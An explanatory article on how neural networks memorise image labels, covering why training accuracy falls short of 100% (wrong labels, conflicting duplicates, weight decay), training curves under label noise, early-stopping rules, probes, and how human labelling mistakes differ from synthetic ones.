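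Their experiments on ImageNet are more convincing. When they trained on small fractions of the dataset, the penalty no longer helped. On ImageNet-LT, a version in which some classes have very few training images, the network trained with the penalty failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 images, and the larger classes only sometimes improved. The penalty in that test was ten times stronger than the best setting for ordinary ImageNet, which may exaggerate the damage, but Feldman's theory predicts this pattern.

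If memorising rare images helps and memorising mistakes hurts, the ideal is to reduce only the harmful part. Distillation, which trains a small network to copy a larger one's class probabilities instead of training it on the labels alone, seems to do some of this. Lukasik and colleagues found that distilled networks memorise less and do better on new images. The reduction was greatest for images whose memorisation scores rise with network size, many of which are ambiguous or mislabelled. A likely reason is that the larger network's probabilities include information missing from the label, such as that a picture labelled "dog" also looks a lot like a cat.

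Memorising a correct label can also do harm. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues study networks that learn a misleading shortcut and memorise the exceptions in *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2025). For example, if nearly all the cows in a training set stand on grass, a network can learn to recognise grass and memorise the few cows on beaches. Its training loss falls to almost zero, so further training does little to teach it what a cow looks like, and it will get most new pictures of cows on beaches wrong.

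## Why training accuracy can stop short of 100%

Training accuracy often stops slightly short of 100%, even though a network that memorises this readily should fit every label in its training set. Researchers sometimes blame wrong labels. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) counted a network's training error as zero once its accuracy on the training set reached 99.6% for ImageNet or 99.9% for six other datasets, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They set the thresholds below 100% because several of the datasets reportedly contain "inconsistencies and mislabels which sometimes prevent absolute memorization".

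Wrong labels and conflicting labels have very different effects on training. A network can fit a wrong label on an image that appears only once in the training set, but it can't fit two different labels on identical images, even when both labels are right.

### The terminal phase

When a network first predicts all its training labels, its loss is still above zero. A label can be the most probable class with a probability of only 0.6, which gives a loss of 0.51. Further training pushes that probability towards one. Papyan and colleagues call the period from the first epoch with zero training error to the end of training the "terminal phase".

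"Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the Terminal Phase of Deep Learning Training" reports the same pattern, called neural collapse, in three types of network trained on seven datasets. In the terminal phase, after training error has reached or nearly reached zero, the features that the last layer receives become nearly identical for all training images with the same label. Each class shrinks towards a single point, and the points for different classes spread out at equal distances from each other.

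The terminal phase starts only when training error reaches zero, so the researchers needed a threshold that networks could reach. Their ImageNet networks trained on 600 images per class, or 600,000 images, so a network at the 99.6% threshold still fails to fit 2,400 labels. On CIFAR, a network at the 99.9% threshold fails to fit 50 of 50,000 labels.

### The sources for the claim

Papyan and colleagues cite three papers on label errors. Ekambaram, Goldgof and Hall (2017) looked for errors in pairs of easily confused ImageNet classes. They used support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, and found 92 mislabelled images, according to Müller and Markert's summary in *Identifying Mislabeled Instances in Classification Datasets* (2019). A 2018 paper by Zhang, going by its title, presents a method for identifying wrong labels, along with examples of them from CIFAR-10 and two simpler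 datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothes).

Müller and Markert trained a network on each dataset they studied, then inspected the training images whose labels got the lowest probabilities from the network. They found questionable labels on 7 of 150 CIFAR-100 images, including ones labelled "camel", "cloud" and "motorcycle", and on 64 of 180 Fashion-MNIST images.

A network that can be used to find wrong labels may still be able to fit them. Müller and Markert warn that a network that overfits memorises all the labels, so the wrong ones no longer stand out. To prevent this, they stopped training early and used heavy dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network at each training step.

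### Wrong labels on unique images

The clearest test is to make nearly all the labels wrong. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every CIFAR-10 training label with a random one and trained several networks without augmentation, dropout or weight decay. About a tenth of the random labels were right by chance. The training accuracies (in per cent) were:

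| Network | Weights (millions) | Original labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Small Inception without batch normalisation | 1.65 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 | 100.0 | 99.82 |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers | 1.74 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Perceptron, one hidden layer | 1.21 | 100.0 | 99.34 |

Inception and AlexNet are designed for images, while a perceptron here is a plain network with no image-specific design. Test accuracy after training on random labels was about 10%, no better than guessing, so the networks had learned nothing general about the classes. The researchers did not adjust the training settings for the random labels, and training took at most a few times longer. When they replaced only some of the labels, the networks still fitted the training set perfectly at every level of noise.

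On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. With a thousand classes, only one random label in a thousand is right by chance, so the network fitted about 1.2 million wrong labels. Zhang and colleagues think better settings would probably have brought accuracy to 100%.

They also prove that a network can, in principle, fit any labels at all if every image is different. A network with one hidden layer needs 2*n* + *d* weights for this, where *n* is the number of images and *d* the number of pixel values in each. For CIFAR-10 that is 2 × 50,000 + 3,072, or about 103,000 weights, far fewer than any network in the table has. The proof works like this:

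1. Combine each image's pixel values into a single number, in such a way that no two images get the same number. The images now lie at separate points along a line.
2. Between each image and the next, add a unit to the network that can change the slope of its output from there on.
3. Go along the line from left to right and set each slope so that the output at the next image equals its label, written as a number. Later changes of slope don't affect earlier images.

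The proof holds whether or not the labels are right. But step 1 fails if two images are identical, because identical images always get the same number.

The proof shows only that suitable weights exist, but the random-label experiments show that ordinary training can find them or come close. Random wrong labels should also be the hardest kind to fit, because no pattern in the other images predicts them. A kayak labelled "canoe" is far easier to fit, because it looks like the images correctly labelled "canoe".

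### How many wrong labels the networks fitted

The thresholds show that Papyan and colleagues' networks fitted most of the wrong labels. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, Northcutt and colleagues estimate that about 6% of ImageNet's validation labels are wrong. If the training labels are wrong at about the same rate, and the 600,000 images are a fair sample, about 36,000 of those images have wrong labels. At 99.6% accuracy, the network fails to fit only 2,400 labels. Even if all 2,400 are wrong, it has fitted the other 33,600, or 93% of all the wrong labels.

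The 6% includes some labels that are right but incomplete. Counting only the wrong labels among the same answers gives 3.4%, which means the network must have fitted at least 88% of the wrong labels. If the rate is instead 12%, as in the newest full re-annotation, it must have fitted at least 97%. The network could have fitted none of the wrong labels only if at most 0.4% of all labels were wrong, which is a thirtieth of the best estimate for the validation set.

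At 99.9% training accuracy, 50 labels remain unfitted in each CIFAR dataset. CIFAR-100 probably has at least 1,800 wrong training labels, so even if all 50 unfitted labels were wrong, the networks fitted at least 97% of the wrong ones. CIFAR-10 has perhaps 110 to 270 wrong labels, so the minimum there is 55% to 81%. These figures are for the start of the terminal phase, and training continued for many epochs afterwards.

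They are minimums for fitting, and some of those labels, such as "canoe" on a kayak, needed no memorising.

### Identical images with different labels

A trained network always gives the same answer for the same pixels. If two identical images are labelled "otter" and "seal", it can predict at most one of the two labels, no matter how large it is or how long it trains.

To find the highest possible training accuracy, sort the training set into groups of identical images. Let *s* be the number of images in a group and *m* the number that have the group's most common label. The network makes one prediction for the whole group, and the best choice is the most common label, which fits *m* images and misses *s* − *m*. Adding up the misses over all the groups gives

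maximum training accuracy = 1 − Σ(*s* − *m*) / *n*,

where *n* is the number of training images. An image with no copies is a group of one and adds nothing to the sum.

Suppose a training set of 50,000 images contains these duplicates:

| Groups | Labels within each group | Misses per group | Total misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 pairs | Both the same | 0 | 0 |
| 20 pairs | Two different | 1 | 20 |
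| 4 triples | Two the same, one different | 1 | 4 |
| 3 triples | Three different | 2 | 6 |

The network must miss at least 30 images, so its training accuracy can't exceed 1 − 30/50,000, or 99.94%. The 100 pairs with matching labels wouldn't lower this limit even if all 200 of their labels were wrong.

Contradictory labels also keep the loss above zero. When two identical images have different labels, as with the laptops and notebooks, the lowest possible loss averages ln 2 (0.69) per image. In the example, the average loss over the whole training set can't fall below about 0.0009. Neural collapse is also impossible for the pair, because identical images have identical features, which can't be at two different class points.

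Two images count as identical here if they are the same when they reach the network. Zhang and colleagues cropped every CIFAR-10 image to its central 28 by 28 pixels, so two images that differed only at the edges would have become the same. Random mirroring has a similar effect. If a training set contains a photograph and its mirror image under different labels, the network trains on the same two versions of the picture for both labels, so it cannot distinguish the two originals.

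The random-label experiment also shows that CIFAR-10's training set has very few exact duplicates. Random labels would have given nine out of ten identical pairs two different labels, and the network could not have fitted both. Its training accuracy was 100.0%, so even allowing for rounding, it misclassified at most about 25 images.

### Near-duplicates and contradictory pairs

If two images with different labels differ by even one pixel value, a network can in principle fit both, but doing so may be hard. Suppose one of two nearly identical images is labelled "otter" and the other "seal", and a network choosing between those two labels must give each image's label a probability of 0.99. The raw score for "otter" then has to be 4.6 higher than the score for "seal" on the first image and 4.6 lower on the second. The difference between the scores has to change by 9.2 over a tiny change in the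 pixels, and the required rate of change doubles if the images are half as far apart.

Another result from Zhang and colleagues fits this account. When they replaced the CIFAR-10 pictures with random pixels, the networks started to fit the labels sooner than they did with real pictures and random labels. The researchers suggest that random images are further apart than real pictures of the same class, and so are easier to give different labels.

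Garg and colleagues found duplicate images with different labels by using their curvature measure, which picks out images where a small change in the pixels has a large effect on the loss. Of the 60 CIFAR-100 training images with the highest curvature, 36 belong to such pairs, as do 45 of the top 100 in ImageNet. One photograph is labelled both "girl" and "baby", and another both "folding chair" and "rocking chair". A third is labelled both "red wine" and "corkscrew". It shows both objects, so neither label is wrong, but a network that predicts one class per image can't fit both.

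Garg and colleagues write that the network memorised these duplicates during training. It may have fitted both labels in a pair if the copies differ slightly, for instance in scale or compression, but it can have fitted only one if they are identical. High curvature doesn't show that it fitted both, because when it can't, its predictions stay uncertain and its loss may therefore stay sensitive to the pixels throughout training.

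These pairs probably account for very little of the shortfall on ImageNet. If all 45 of those images were exact copies and each belonged to a different pair, they would lower the maximum accuracy by less than 0.004 points. There are certainly more such pairs. *Automated Data Quality at Scale*, a case study by Athalye and Liu from a company that sells software for finding such problems, reports hundreds of duplicated images in the ImageNet training set. Many have different labels, and some appear three times with three labels. But even a thousand pairs with conflicting labels would lower the maximum only to 99.92%.

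These pairs would matter even less in Papyan and colleagues' experiment, which used fewer than half of the training images. If those images were chosen at random, both members of a pair had about a 22% chance of being included, so a thousand pairs in the full dataset would leave about 220 in the sample. That is less than a tenth of the 2,400 images the threshold allows for.

On CIFAR-100, duplicates could explain much more. The 36 images form 18 pairs if both members of every pair are on the list, and as many as 36 pairs if none of the partners are. If the copies are exact, the maximum training accuracy is 99.96% with 18 pairs and 99.93% with 36, and any pairs outside the top 60 could lower it further. A threshold of 99.9% is therefore a sensible precaution for CIFAR-100, but because copies of the same image have contradictory labels, not because labels are wrong.

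A full count of pairs of identical or nearly identical images with conflicting labels would make these limits much firmer. Aghabagherloo, Abadi and colleagues, in *Impact of Data Duplication on Deep Neural Network-Based Image Classifiers*, point out that duplicates within image training sets have received little attention. Their CIFAR-10 experiments add copies of randomly chosen images, so they test the effect of duplication, not of conflicting labels.

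### Causes in the training method

Training settings can lower training accuracy by far more than duplicates do. Zhang and colleagues trained the larger Inception network on ImageNet's original labels with different combinations of augmentation, dropout and weight decay. The accuracies are in per cent:

| Augmentation | Dropout | Weight decay | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
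| No | No | No | 99.53 | 59.80 |
| No | No | Yes | 90.60 | 67.18 |
| Yes | No | No | 92.33 | 72.95 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 92.18 | 77.84 |

The networks were all trained on the same labels, but the number of training images they failed to fit ranged from about 6,000 to 120,000. Those with lower training accuracy did better on new images, so training accuracy below 100% is not necessarily a problem.

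Even when the network missed a training label, it usually came close. In the two runs without augmentation, the original label was among the network's five most probable classes for 100.0% of the training images, which, allowing for rounding, leaves at most about 640 exceptions. Many of the near misses are probably photographs of several objects, or of things like laptops that fit two classes equally well.

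Augmentation lowers training accuracy because the network has to fit many versions of each image. The reported accuracy can also be lower than the finished network's accuracy on the unaltered images, because training software often measures it on the altered images and averages it over an epoch in which the network was still changing.

Weight decay adds a penalty for large weights, so training has to balance the lower loss from fitting one more label against the penalty for the larger weights this may require. For a cat labelled "dog", fitting the label might reduce the loss on that image from 4.6 to almost zero. Averaged over 50,000 images, the loss falls by only 0.00009, and if the penalty rises by more than that, the best solution leaves the label unfitted. Weight decay matters most for near-duplicates with contradictory labels, since fitting both labels requires a steep change in the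 model's output, which usually needs large weights. When Garg and colleagues trained with weight decay, only a few of the duplicates remained among the images with the highest curvature.

Wrong labels can prevent complete memorisation, but only in a limited sense. They strongly influence which images stay unfitted, while the training method determines how many do. When Zhang and colleagues trained an Inception network on random ImageNet labels, adding weight decay lowered its training accuracy from 95.2% to 87.8%, but the network still fitted most of the wrong labels.

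The effect of weight decay also depends on the network. With weight decay, the small Inception network still fitted random CIFAR-10 labels perfectly, whereas the small AlexNet failed to learn them. A network can also be too small to fit the labels, although the proof suggests that this is rarely the problem on CIFAR. The perceptron with one hidden layer had more than ten times as many weights as the proof requires and still missed 0.66% of the random labels. Weights that fit every label probably exist for that network, but training did not find them.

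Training may also end before the network fits every example. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) gives the extreme case of a network trained for less than one epoch. The network doesn't fit its training set or undergo neural collapse, but it can perform as well on new data as one that fits every training example. Short training is common with very large datasets, so low training accuracy there is weak evidence of wrong labels.

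Papyan and colleagues used no augmentation or dropout, but they did use weight decay, and they trained for 300 epochs on ImageNet and 350 on the other datasets. For each combination of network and dataset, they tried 10 to 25 learning rates and kept the one with the best final test error, which may not be the one that fits the most training labels. The 2,400 images that their ImageNet threshold allows to go unfitted probably include many with wrong labels, because those take longest to fit. With weaker weight decay or more training, the networks could probably have fitted nearly all of them.

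### Finding the cause of a shortfall

The first step is to measure training accuracy with the finished network, on training images without random alterations and with dropout switched off. If the result is much higher than the figure reported during training, most of the shortfall came from how accuracy was measured during training.

The next step is to calculate the maximum from the formula. A program can hash each image after cropping and scaling (a hash is a short code computed from the pixels), group the images with the same hash, and compare their labels. This takes far less work than measuring curvature. *The worst kind of duplicate* suggests the tool imagehash, which gives similar images the same or similar codes. It is useful for finding near-duplicates, but these should go on a separate list for a person to check, because only exact matches belong in the formula.

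If accuracy is still below the maximum, the remaining causes can be tested one at a time:

| Possible cause | Change to make | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | Train without it | Accuracy rises |
| Weight decay or dropout | Train without each in turn | Accuracy rises |
| Short training | Repeat with a longer schedule | Accuracy rises |
| Small network | Use a wider network with the same settings | Accuracy rises |
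| Contradictory near-duplicates | Remove one image from each pair | The remaining images become easy to fit |
| Wrong labels | Correct the labels of unfitted images | The network fits the corrected labels |

A longer training schedule is a better test of whether a network can fit more labels than a few extra epochs at the end. The learning rate is usually very low by then (Papyan and colleagues divided theirs by ten twice), so the network may hardly change even if it could fit more.

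The last test in the table needs a comparison. A network may fit a corrected label simply because right labels are easier to fit, so its success doesn't show that it was unable to fit the wrong one. One way to check is to give 500 randomly chosen CIFAR images random wrong labels and train with the usual settings. If the network fits nearly all 500, wrong labels alone can't explain the shortfall. If it fails to fit most of them, the settings are preventing it from fitting such labels, and repeating the test without weight decay or augmentation will show which setting is responsible.

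Training several times from different starting weights and comparing the images that remain unfitted also helps to tell contradictory pairs from isolated wrong labels. When two identical images have different labels, the network's prediction fails to match at least one of the labels in every run, but not always the same one, and the loss on each image is usually near 0.69. An image with an isolated wrong label is more likely to have a high loss for much of training, which then falls if the network fits the label.

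### Choosing and reporting a threshold

A training accuracy threshold has to be below the maximum that the duplicates allow, or no network can reach it. How far below depends on its purpose. In a study of what happens after a network has fitted its labels, the number of images it has not fitted should be small compared with the effect being measured. This number depends on the size of the dataset as well as the percentage, since 0.1% is 50 images on CIFAR and about 1,300 on the full ImageNet training set.

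Papyan and colleagues' results show why the choice of starting point matters. From the start of the terminal phase to the last epoch, test accuracy rose by a median of 0.35 points over all their networks and datasets. On ImageNet, one network gained 2.9 points, from 47.3% to 50.1%, but the other two lost 1.0 and 2.7 points. Up to 2,400 labels were still unfitted when the terminal phase began, so some of the change may come from fitting those last, difficult labels rather than from growing confidence in labels already fitted. Repeating the comparison from a second starting point, such as 99.9% training accuracy, would help separate the two effects.

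Reaching a training accuracy threshold doesn't guarantee neural collapse, in which the features within each class become nearly identical. Hui and colleagues found collapse on the training set in most of their experiments, but not with one type of network on CIFAR-10. Collapse was also weaker with larger training sets. Researchers should therefore measure collapse directly instead of inferring it from training accuracy.

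A useful report gives the threshold as a percentage and a number of images, the maximum accuracy that exact duplicates allow, and how accuracy was measured. For the example dataset above, it might read: "We count the training set as fitted at 99.9% accuracy, which leaves 50 of 50,000 images unfitted. We measured accuracy after each epoch on unaltered images. Exact duplicates with different labels limit training accuracy to 99.94%." The report should also give the weight decay, the augmentation and the number of epochs, and state whether the main result changes at a second threshold. Anyone who attributes the unfitted images to wrong labels should first inspect those images.

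## Reading training curves when some labels are wrong

Training accuracy counts right and wrong labels alike, so a single training curve can't show whether a network is learning the classes or memorising mistakes. Researchers who know which labels are wrong can plot accuracy separately for the right and wrong labels. When the wrong labels in an image dataset are synthetic, the network usually learns the classes first and fits the wrong labels later. This order is less clear when the wrong labels are human mistakes, and it reverses in at least one kind of task.

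### Splitting the curve

Three curves are more useful than one: the share of right labels that the network fits, the share of wrong labels that it fits, and the share of mislabelled images for which it predicts the true class anyway. If *r* is the share of labels that are wrong, then

training accuracy = (1 − *r*) × right labels fitted + *r* × wrong labels fitted.

Suppose an experimenter gives 10,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images random wrong labels, so that *r* is 0.2, and the curves come out like this (in per cent):

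| Epoch | Training accuracy | Right labels fitted | Wrong labels fitted | Mislabelled images given their true class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.8 | 60 | 4 | 60 |
| 8 | 77.8 | 97 | 1 | 96 |
| 15 | 80.0 | 98 | 8 | 88 |
| 40 | 88.4 | 98 | 50 | 41 |
| 150 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 98 | 1 |

Training accuracy pauses near 80% and then climbs again. The other columns show that the network had learned the classes by epoch 8 and spent most of the remaining time fitting the wrong labels. Someone who saw only the training accuracy column might attribute the pause to the learning rate.

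If 20% of the training labels are wrong, a training accuracy of 80% doesn't show which labels the network has fitted. It could have fitted all of the right labels and none of the wrong ones, three-quarters of the right labels and all of the wrong ones, or 80% of each.

Some predictions match a wrong label by chance. At epoch 1 in the example, the network predicts a class other than the true one for 40% of the mislabelled images. The wrong labels are spread evenly over nine classes, so about a ninth of those predictions, or 4.4% of the mislabelled images, should match the given label. The 4% in the table is therefore no sign that the network has begun to memorise.

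### Why shared patterns usually come first

When some training labels are wrong, accuracy on correctly labelled test images rises early and then falls as the network fits more of its training set. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, trace this two-phase behaviour to Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), who found that networks learn simple patterns first.

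Adding up the gradients shows why random wrong labels barely slow a network down early in training. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of cats. With 20% random noise, 4,000 of them keep the label "cat", and each of the other nine classes gets about 111. For every image, cross-entropy loss pushes the score of the given label up by one minus its probability, and pushes every other score down by its own probability. At the start, all ten probabilities are about 0.1. Over all the cat images, the net push on "cat" is therefore 4,000 − 5,000 × 0.1 = 3,500 upwards, while the net push on "dog" is 5,000 × 0.1 − 111 = 389 downwards. These totals apply to any feature that all cats share, so the network soon links such features to "cat".

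The totals reach zero when the network gives every cat a probability of 0.8 for "cat" and about 0.022 for each other class. It then predicts "cat" for all 5,000 images and fits 80% of their labels, which is where the curve pauses in the example. The loss is 0.22 on a correctly labelled cat and 3.8 on a mislabelled one. Features that all cats share can't reduce the average loss further, so the network can improve only by using details that distinguish individual cats. Real networks start learning those details before they finish learning the shared features, so the two phases overlap.

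Huang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, make the same split in a simplified two-layer network. In their model, an image consists of a pattern that identifies its class and irrelevant detail that no other image shares. They write each weight vector as its starting value, plus a multiple of the shared pattern, plus a separate multiple of each training image's own detail. All *n* images contribute to the shared part, but only one contributes to each of the others. Which part grows faster depends on

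*n* × (strength of pattern / strength of detail)².

If this number is far below one, ordinary training drives the training loss towards zero by memorising detail, and the test error stays at 24% or more, even though every label is right. Training therefore learns shared patterns first only if the pattern is clear enough or enough images share it.

Measurements on real networks fit this account. Bathula and Joshi counted the different directions in which individual images adjust the last layer. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this count peaked at about 29 with no added label noise, 63 with 20% noise and 97 with 60%. They also checked whether difficult images could explain the rise. Correctly labelled images with a high loss contributed almost nothing to it, while wrong labels that the network had already fitted contributed a lot.

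### The timing on MNIST

Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, give the most detailed timings. They trained a perceptron with two hidden layers on MNIST's 60,000 handwritten digits for 200 epochs, without dropout or weight decay. They replaced 20% to 80% of the labels with random wrong ones and ran each setting ten times. Test accuracy is measured against MNIST's original labels, and all results are averages:

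| Wrong labels (%) | True class predicted for mislabelled images, epoch 5 (%) | Epoch of best test accuracy | Epoch when 10% of wrong labels were fitted | Epoch when 50% were fitted | Best test accuracy (%) | Final test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 96.3 | 5.6 | 11.0 | 18.2 | 97.3 | 85.5 |
| 40 | 95.7 | 4.9 | 12.0 | 20.1 | 96.5 | 65.9 |
| 60 | 93.8 | 4.1 | 11.8 | 20.9 | 94.8 | 43.0 |
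| 80 | 82.8 | 3.1 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 86.3 | 20.0 |

At epoch 5, training accuracy was 79.0%, 59.1%, 39.3% and 20.0%, almost exactly the share of correct labels in each case. Even with 80% of labels wrong, the network predicted the true class for most mislabelled digits. Among images of a given digit, the true class was still the most common label, at 20%, compared with about 9% for each wrong class.

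Test accuracy peaked at epochs 3 to 6, when the network had fitted less than a tenth of the wrong labels. By the end of training, it had fallen close to the share of training labels that were correct, as would be expected if the network gave each test digit the label of a similar training digit.

The shares for the true class and the wrong label don't always add up to 100%. With 80% noise, the network's prediction matched neither for 36% of the mislabelled digits around epoch 16, but for only 3% by epoch 200. The true-class share can therefore fall before the wrong-label share rises by the same amount.

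None of these noisy runs reached 99.9% training accuracy. They ended between 96.3% and 99.2%, with 96% to 98% of the wrong labels fitted. They fell short because they were trained with Adam, a common rule for setting the size of each adjustment, at a constant learning rate. When Baygorrea and Gomes switched to plain stochastic gradient descent with momentum, every noisy run reached 99.9%, typically between epochs 113 and 122. Runs without added noise reached it at about epoch 18.

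The order of events was similar on Fashion-MNIST. Both datasets are simple and the network was small, so the epoch numbers won't transfer to a ResNet on CIFAR, where random cropping and mirroring also delay memorisation.

### When to stop

If test accuracy peaks before the network fits the wrong labels, ending the training early should help. The difficulty is to find the peak without correctly labelled images. Baygorrea and Gomes compared several rules by how many points of test accuracy each lost relative to the best epoch:

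| Stopping rule | 20% wrong | 40% wrong | 60% wrong | 80% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train for all 200 epochs | 12.0 | 30.8 | 52.0 | 66.3 |
| Stop when training loss levels off | 12.1 | 28.9 | 50.2 | 65.1 |
| Best accuracy on 1,000 held-out images with noisy labels | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Label Wave | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

Stopping training only once the training loss levels off is about as bad as not stopping early at all, because the loss keeps falling while the network memorises the wrong labels.

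Held-out images can show when a network's true accuracy peaks, even though their labels are as noisy as the training labels, because the network can't have memorised the held-out labels. If the network's true accuracy is *A* and a fraction *r* of the labels are wrong, spread evenly over the other nine classes, its measured accuracy is (1 − *r*)*A* + *r*(1 − *A*)/9. This rises with *A* as long as fewer than 90% of the labels are wrong. With 20% noise, a fall in true accuracy from 97.3% to 85.5% lowers measured accuracy from 77.9% to 68.7%.

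Label Wave (Yuan and colleagues, 2024) chooses when to stop training without using held-out images. It counts how many training images get a different prediction from one epoch to the next, and stops training when that count reaches its first low point. Predictions change less as the network learns the classes, then change more when it begins to fit wrong labels.

Both rules could fail on mistakes that follow a pattern. If kayaks are labelled "canoe" in both the training and held-out sets, a network scores higher by repeating the mistake, and the curve gives no sign that training should stop.

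### A task where wrong labels come first

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found the opposite order on modular arithmetic, where networks fitted wrong answers sooner than right ones. They trained two-layer networks to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. The training set was half of the 12,769 possible sums, with some answers replaced by random wrong ones. The order was the same with four optimisers, and whether or not the network was large enough to fit every answer. The gap was wider when fewer answers were wrong.

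Liu and Lu explain this with gradients. For a small step, the improvement per example in a group is proportional to

*g*(group) · (*g*(right) + *g*(wrong)) / number of examples in the group,

where *g* is the sum of a group's gradients. They found that the gradients of the right and wrong answers partly opposed each other at the start. Each step still improved both groups, but it improved the wrong answers more per example. They attribute the difference to the small size of the wrong group. Size alone can't be the reason, though, because a smaller group also has a smaller total gradient.

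Part of the reason may be that each answer appears exactly once in every row of the addition table, so a right answer gets no support from the other right answers in its row. A random wrong answer often does, because it is the right answer to another sum in that row, and that sum has about an even chance of being in the training set. This would also explain the wider gap at low noise, where more of the neighbouring answers are right. In image datasets, right labels do support each other, because a picture of a cat looks like other pictures of cats, and most of those are labelled "cat".

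The training methods also differ. Liu and Lu computed each adjustment from the whole training set, so each epoch had one adjustment. Baygorrea and Gomes computed each from 256 images, so each epoch had about 235. Liu and Lu expect small batches to weaken or remove the effect, because an adjustment that helps fit the wrong labels in one batch seldom helps fit those in the next.

The paper also reports that the network fits wrong labels before right ones on MNIST, but its figures don't support this. With 5% of the labels wrong, the network's predictions matched 10.9% of the wrong labels and 2.9% of the right ones after one epoch. A network that gets only 2.9% of the digits right should match about (100 − 2.9)/9 = 10.8% of the wrong labels by chance, so this one was doing worse than guessing and had not yet fitted the wrong labels. After the second epoch, it matched 46% of the right labels and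 6.5% of the wrong ones, again close to the 6% expected by chance. The reversed order is therefore well supported for modular arithmetic but not for images.

### Recovering the true classes from a memorising network

When test accuracy falls late in training, the network may still contain most of what it had learned about the classes. Liu and Lu showed this for modular addition, which networks solve with weights that rise and fall like waves. When they kept only the strongest wave in each hidden unit, networks trained on data with 80% wrong answers reached nearly perfect test accuracy. This method requires knowing what form the solution takes, which nobody knows for photographs.

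Ketha and Ramaswamy tried more general methods on image networks. They trained perceptrons, convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-18 on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, with up to 100% of the labels reassigned at random. At regular intervals they took the features from one layer and classified test images with a separate, simple rule, called a probe:

1. Group the training images by their given labels, including the wrong ones.
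2. For each group, find the main directions in which its features vary.
3. Assign each test image to the class whose directions lie closest to its own features.

The probe doesn't need corrected labels. If most images labelled "cat" show cats, the few mislabelled dogs have little influence on the directions for that class.

In most of the networks, the probe's accuracy rose along with the network's test accuracy. After the peak, the network's accuracy fell a long way, while the probe's accuracy in the best layers usually fell less and then levelled off. A standard probe, which learns its weights by reducing the loss on the noisy labels, mostly did worse, probably because it can fit the wrong labels too.

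Ketha and Ramaswamy also used a version of the probe with one direction per class to modify the network itself. They replaced the last layer's weights with these directions and set its biases to zero. When they did this late in training, test accuracy improved in most cases without further training. So the features still separated the true classes, but the original last layer had been using them to reproduce the wrong labels.

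ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 was the main exception. At the lower noise levels, the replacement made the network worse. Its best probe results came from the earliest layers, and with heavy noise, probes on those layers beat the network's best test accuracy even before training. Random early layers evidently preserve enough of the image for a simple classifier to work, so a good probe result there is little evidence of what the network learned in training. Plots of probe accuracy should include the untrained network for comparison.

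### Why human mistakes behave differently

Human mistakes do more damage than random ones, even when the same classes get mixed up equally often. To test this, *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* matched each set of CIFAR-N labels with a synthetic version. If workers had called 10% of the deer "horse", the synthetic version gave that label to a random 10% of the deer. The test accuracies of a ResNet-34 (in per cent) were:

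| Training labels | Wrong | Human mistakes | Synthetic, same mix-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, majority answer | 9.0 | 87.8 | 92.1 |
| CIFAR-10N, one worker's answers | 17.2 | 85.0 | 91.0 |
| CIFAR-10N, worst answer | 40.2 | 77.7 | 86.7 |
| CIFAR-100N | 40.2 | 55.5 | 56.7 |

With the original labels, the network reached 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 76.7% on CIFAR-100. Synthetic mistakes on 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels therefore lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point, while human mistakes lowered it by five.

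The difference comes from which images get the wrong label. When the researchers sorted each class into five groups of similar images, the pattern of mistakes varied between groups, which chance alone can't explain. Workers mistake deer for horses when the deer look like horses, rather than at random, and a network can learn that rule.

Lim, Larson and Leach (2024), in *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise*, used memorisation scores to compare human labelling mistakes with synthetic ones. They trained 1,500 networks on one worker's labels from CIFAR-10N, leaving out a random 30% of the images under study each time, and repeated the procedure with the matching synthetic labels. They expected the human mistakes to have lower scores, since a network can predict them from similar images. Instead, low scores were more common among the synthetic mistakes.

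Splitting the score into its two parts explained the surprise. A label gets a low score if networks usually predict it whether or not they trained on the image, and also if they hardly ever predict it. Many of the synthetic mistakes had low scores because the networks never fitted them at all. The human mistakes more often had high probabilities in both cases, so the networks had learned them without memorising. Many of these images formed tight clusters, such as a group of deer that workers had called horses. (Some of those animals look like moose, so CIFAR-10's original label may be wrong as well.)

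To check that clusters cause trouble, Lim and colleagues made synthetic noise that relabels whole clusters of similar images. They compared it with noise on images that are hard for a network to classify. With 35% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, every training method they tried did 4.5 to 9 points worse on the clustered noise.

The network fits mistakes of this kind while it learns the classes, so on a split training curve the share of wrong labels fitted starts rising before any pause, and stopping early can't avoid them. People also make isolated mistakes, which the network has to memorise later. Bathula and Joshi found that people had mislabelled 94 of the 100 images that contributed most to the spread in gradient directions on CIFAR-10N's noisiest labels, although only about 40% of the labels were wrong. The spread began on average 29 epochs before test accuracy dropped noticeably.

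Holding out some images helps separate memorised mistakes from those a network learned as a pattern. Suppose a network has fitted 60% of the human mistakes in its training set and also predicts 25% of the human mistakes on held-out images. The 25% is what it learned as a pattern, and the 35-point difference estimates the average memorisation score of the mistakes. With random mistakes, the held-out figure should stay near chance.

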